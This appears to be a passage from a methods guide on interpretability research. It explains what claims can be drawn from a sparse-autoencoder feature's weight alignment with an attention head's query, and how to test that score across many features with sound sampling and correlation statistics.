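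In the table, "alignment" means the score beats the null model the researcher chose in advance. "Local effect" means a change anywhere in the head's attention pattern, and "behavioural effect" means a change in the logit difference.

| Alignment | Local effect | Behavioural effect | Strongest sentence the outcome permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | On prompts like these, the feature affects the output through this head's query, and the weights gave a sign of it. |
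| Present | Present | Absent | The feature changes where this head attends, with no effect on this output large enough to matter. |
| Present | Absent | Absent | The head's weights respond to the feature, but the connection has no appreciable effect on these prompts. |
| Absent | Present | Present | The feature affects the output through this head's query, although its alignment is unremarkable. |
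| Absent | Present | Absent | The feature changes where this head attends, although its alignment is unremarkable and this output doesn't depend on it. |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | This connection has no appreciable effect on these prompts. |
| Either | Absent | Present | None until someone has checked the code, since an edit to one query can act only through that head's attention. |

The month feature has both effects. It belongs in the first row if the researcher chose random vectors as the null model and in the fourth if the researcher chose matched features. The feature helps the model name the right month through head 5's query, and its alignment with this head is above chance but ordinary for a feature from this SAE.

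### Testing the score on many features

A single feature can't show whether $C_Q$ predicts causal effects in general, so the researcher samples features across the full range of scores, for instance 30 from each tenth of the ranking. They remove each feature from head 5's query on 20 prompts where it is active, average the size of the change in attention over those prompts, and compute the rank correlation between the 300 scores and the 300 average effects. Features are the independent units, so the 6,000 interventions provide only 300 data points. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.58, compared with about 0.16 to 0.73 for 30 features.

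Testing only the highest-scoring features can make the same score look weak or strong, depending on what those features are compared with. Suppose scores and effects are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across all features. Within the top tenth, the scores vary so little that the correlation drops to about 0.23. But if we pair each feature in the top tenth with one from the bottom tenth, the high scorer has the larger effect about 92% of the time, even though the score explains only a quarter of the variation in effects. The success rates of 88–100% that Liu and Deng report for flagged features therefore don't show how well their scores would rank the whole dictionary. Testing only high scorers also overlooks the connections that the score misses, such as those of features with a low alignment but a large activation.

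To see whether the weights help predict the effects better than activation alone, the researcher can correlate the effects with $C_Q$, with the average activation, and with the product of the two. If activation alone gives 0.60 and the product gives 0.75, the weights have improved the prediction. If the product does no better than activation alone, there is no evidence that $C_Q$ adds anything, even if $C_Q$ correlates with the effects by itself.
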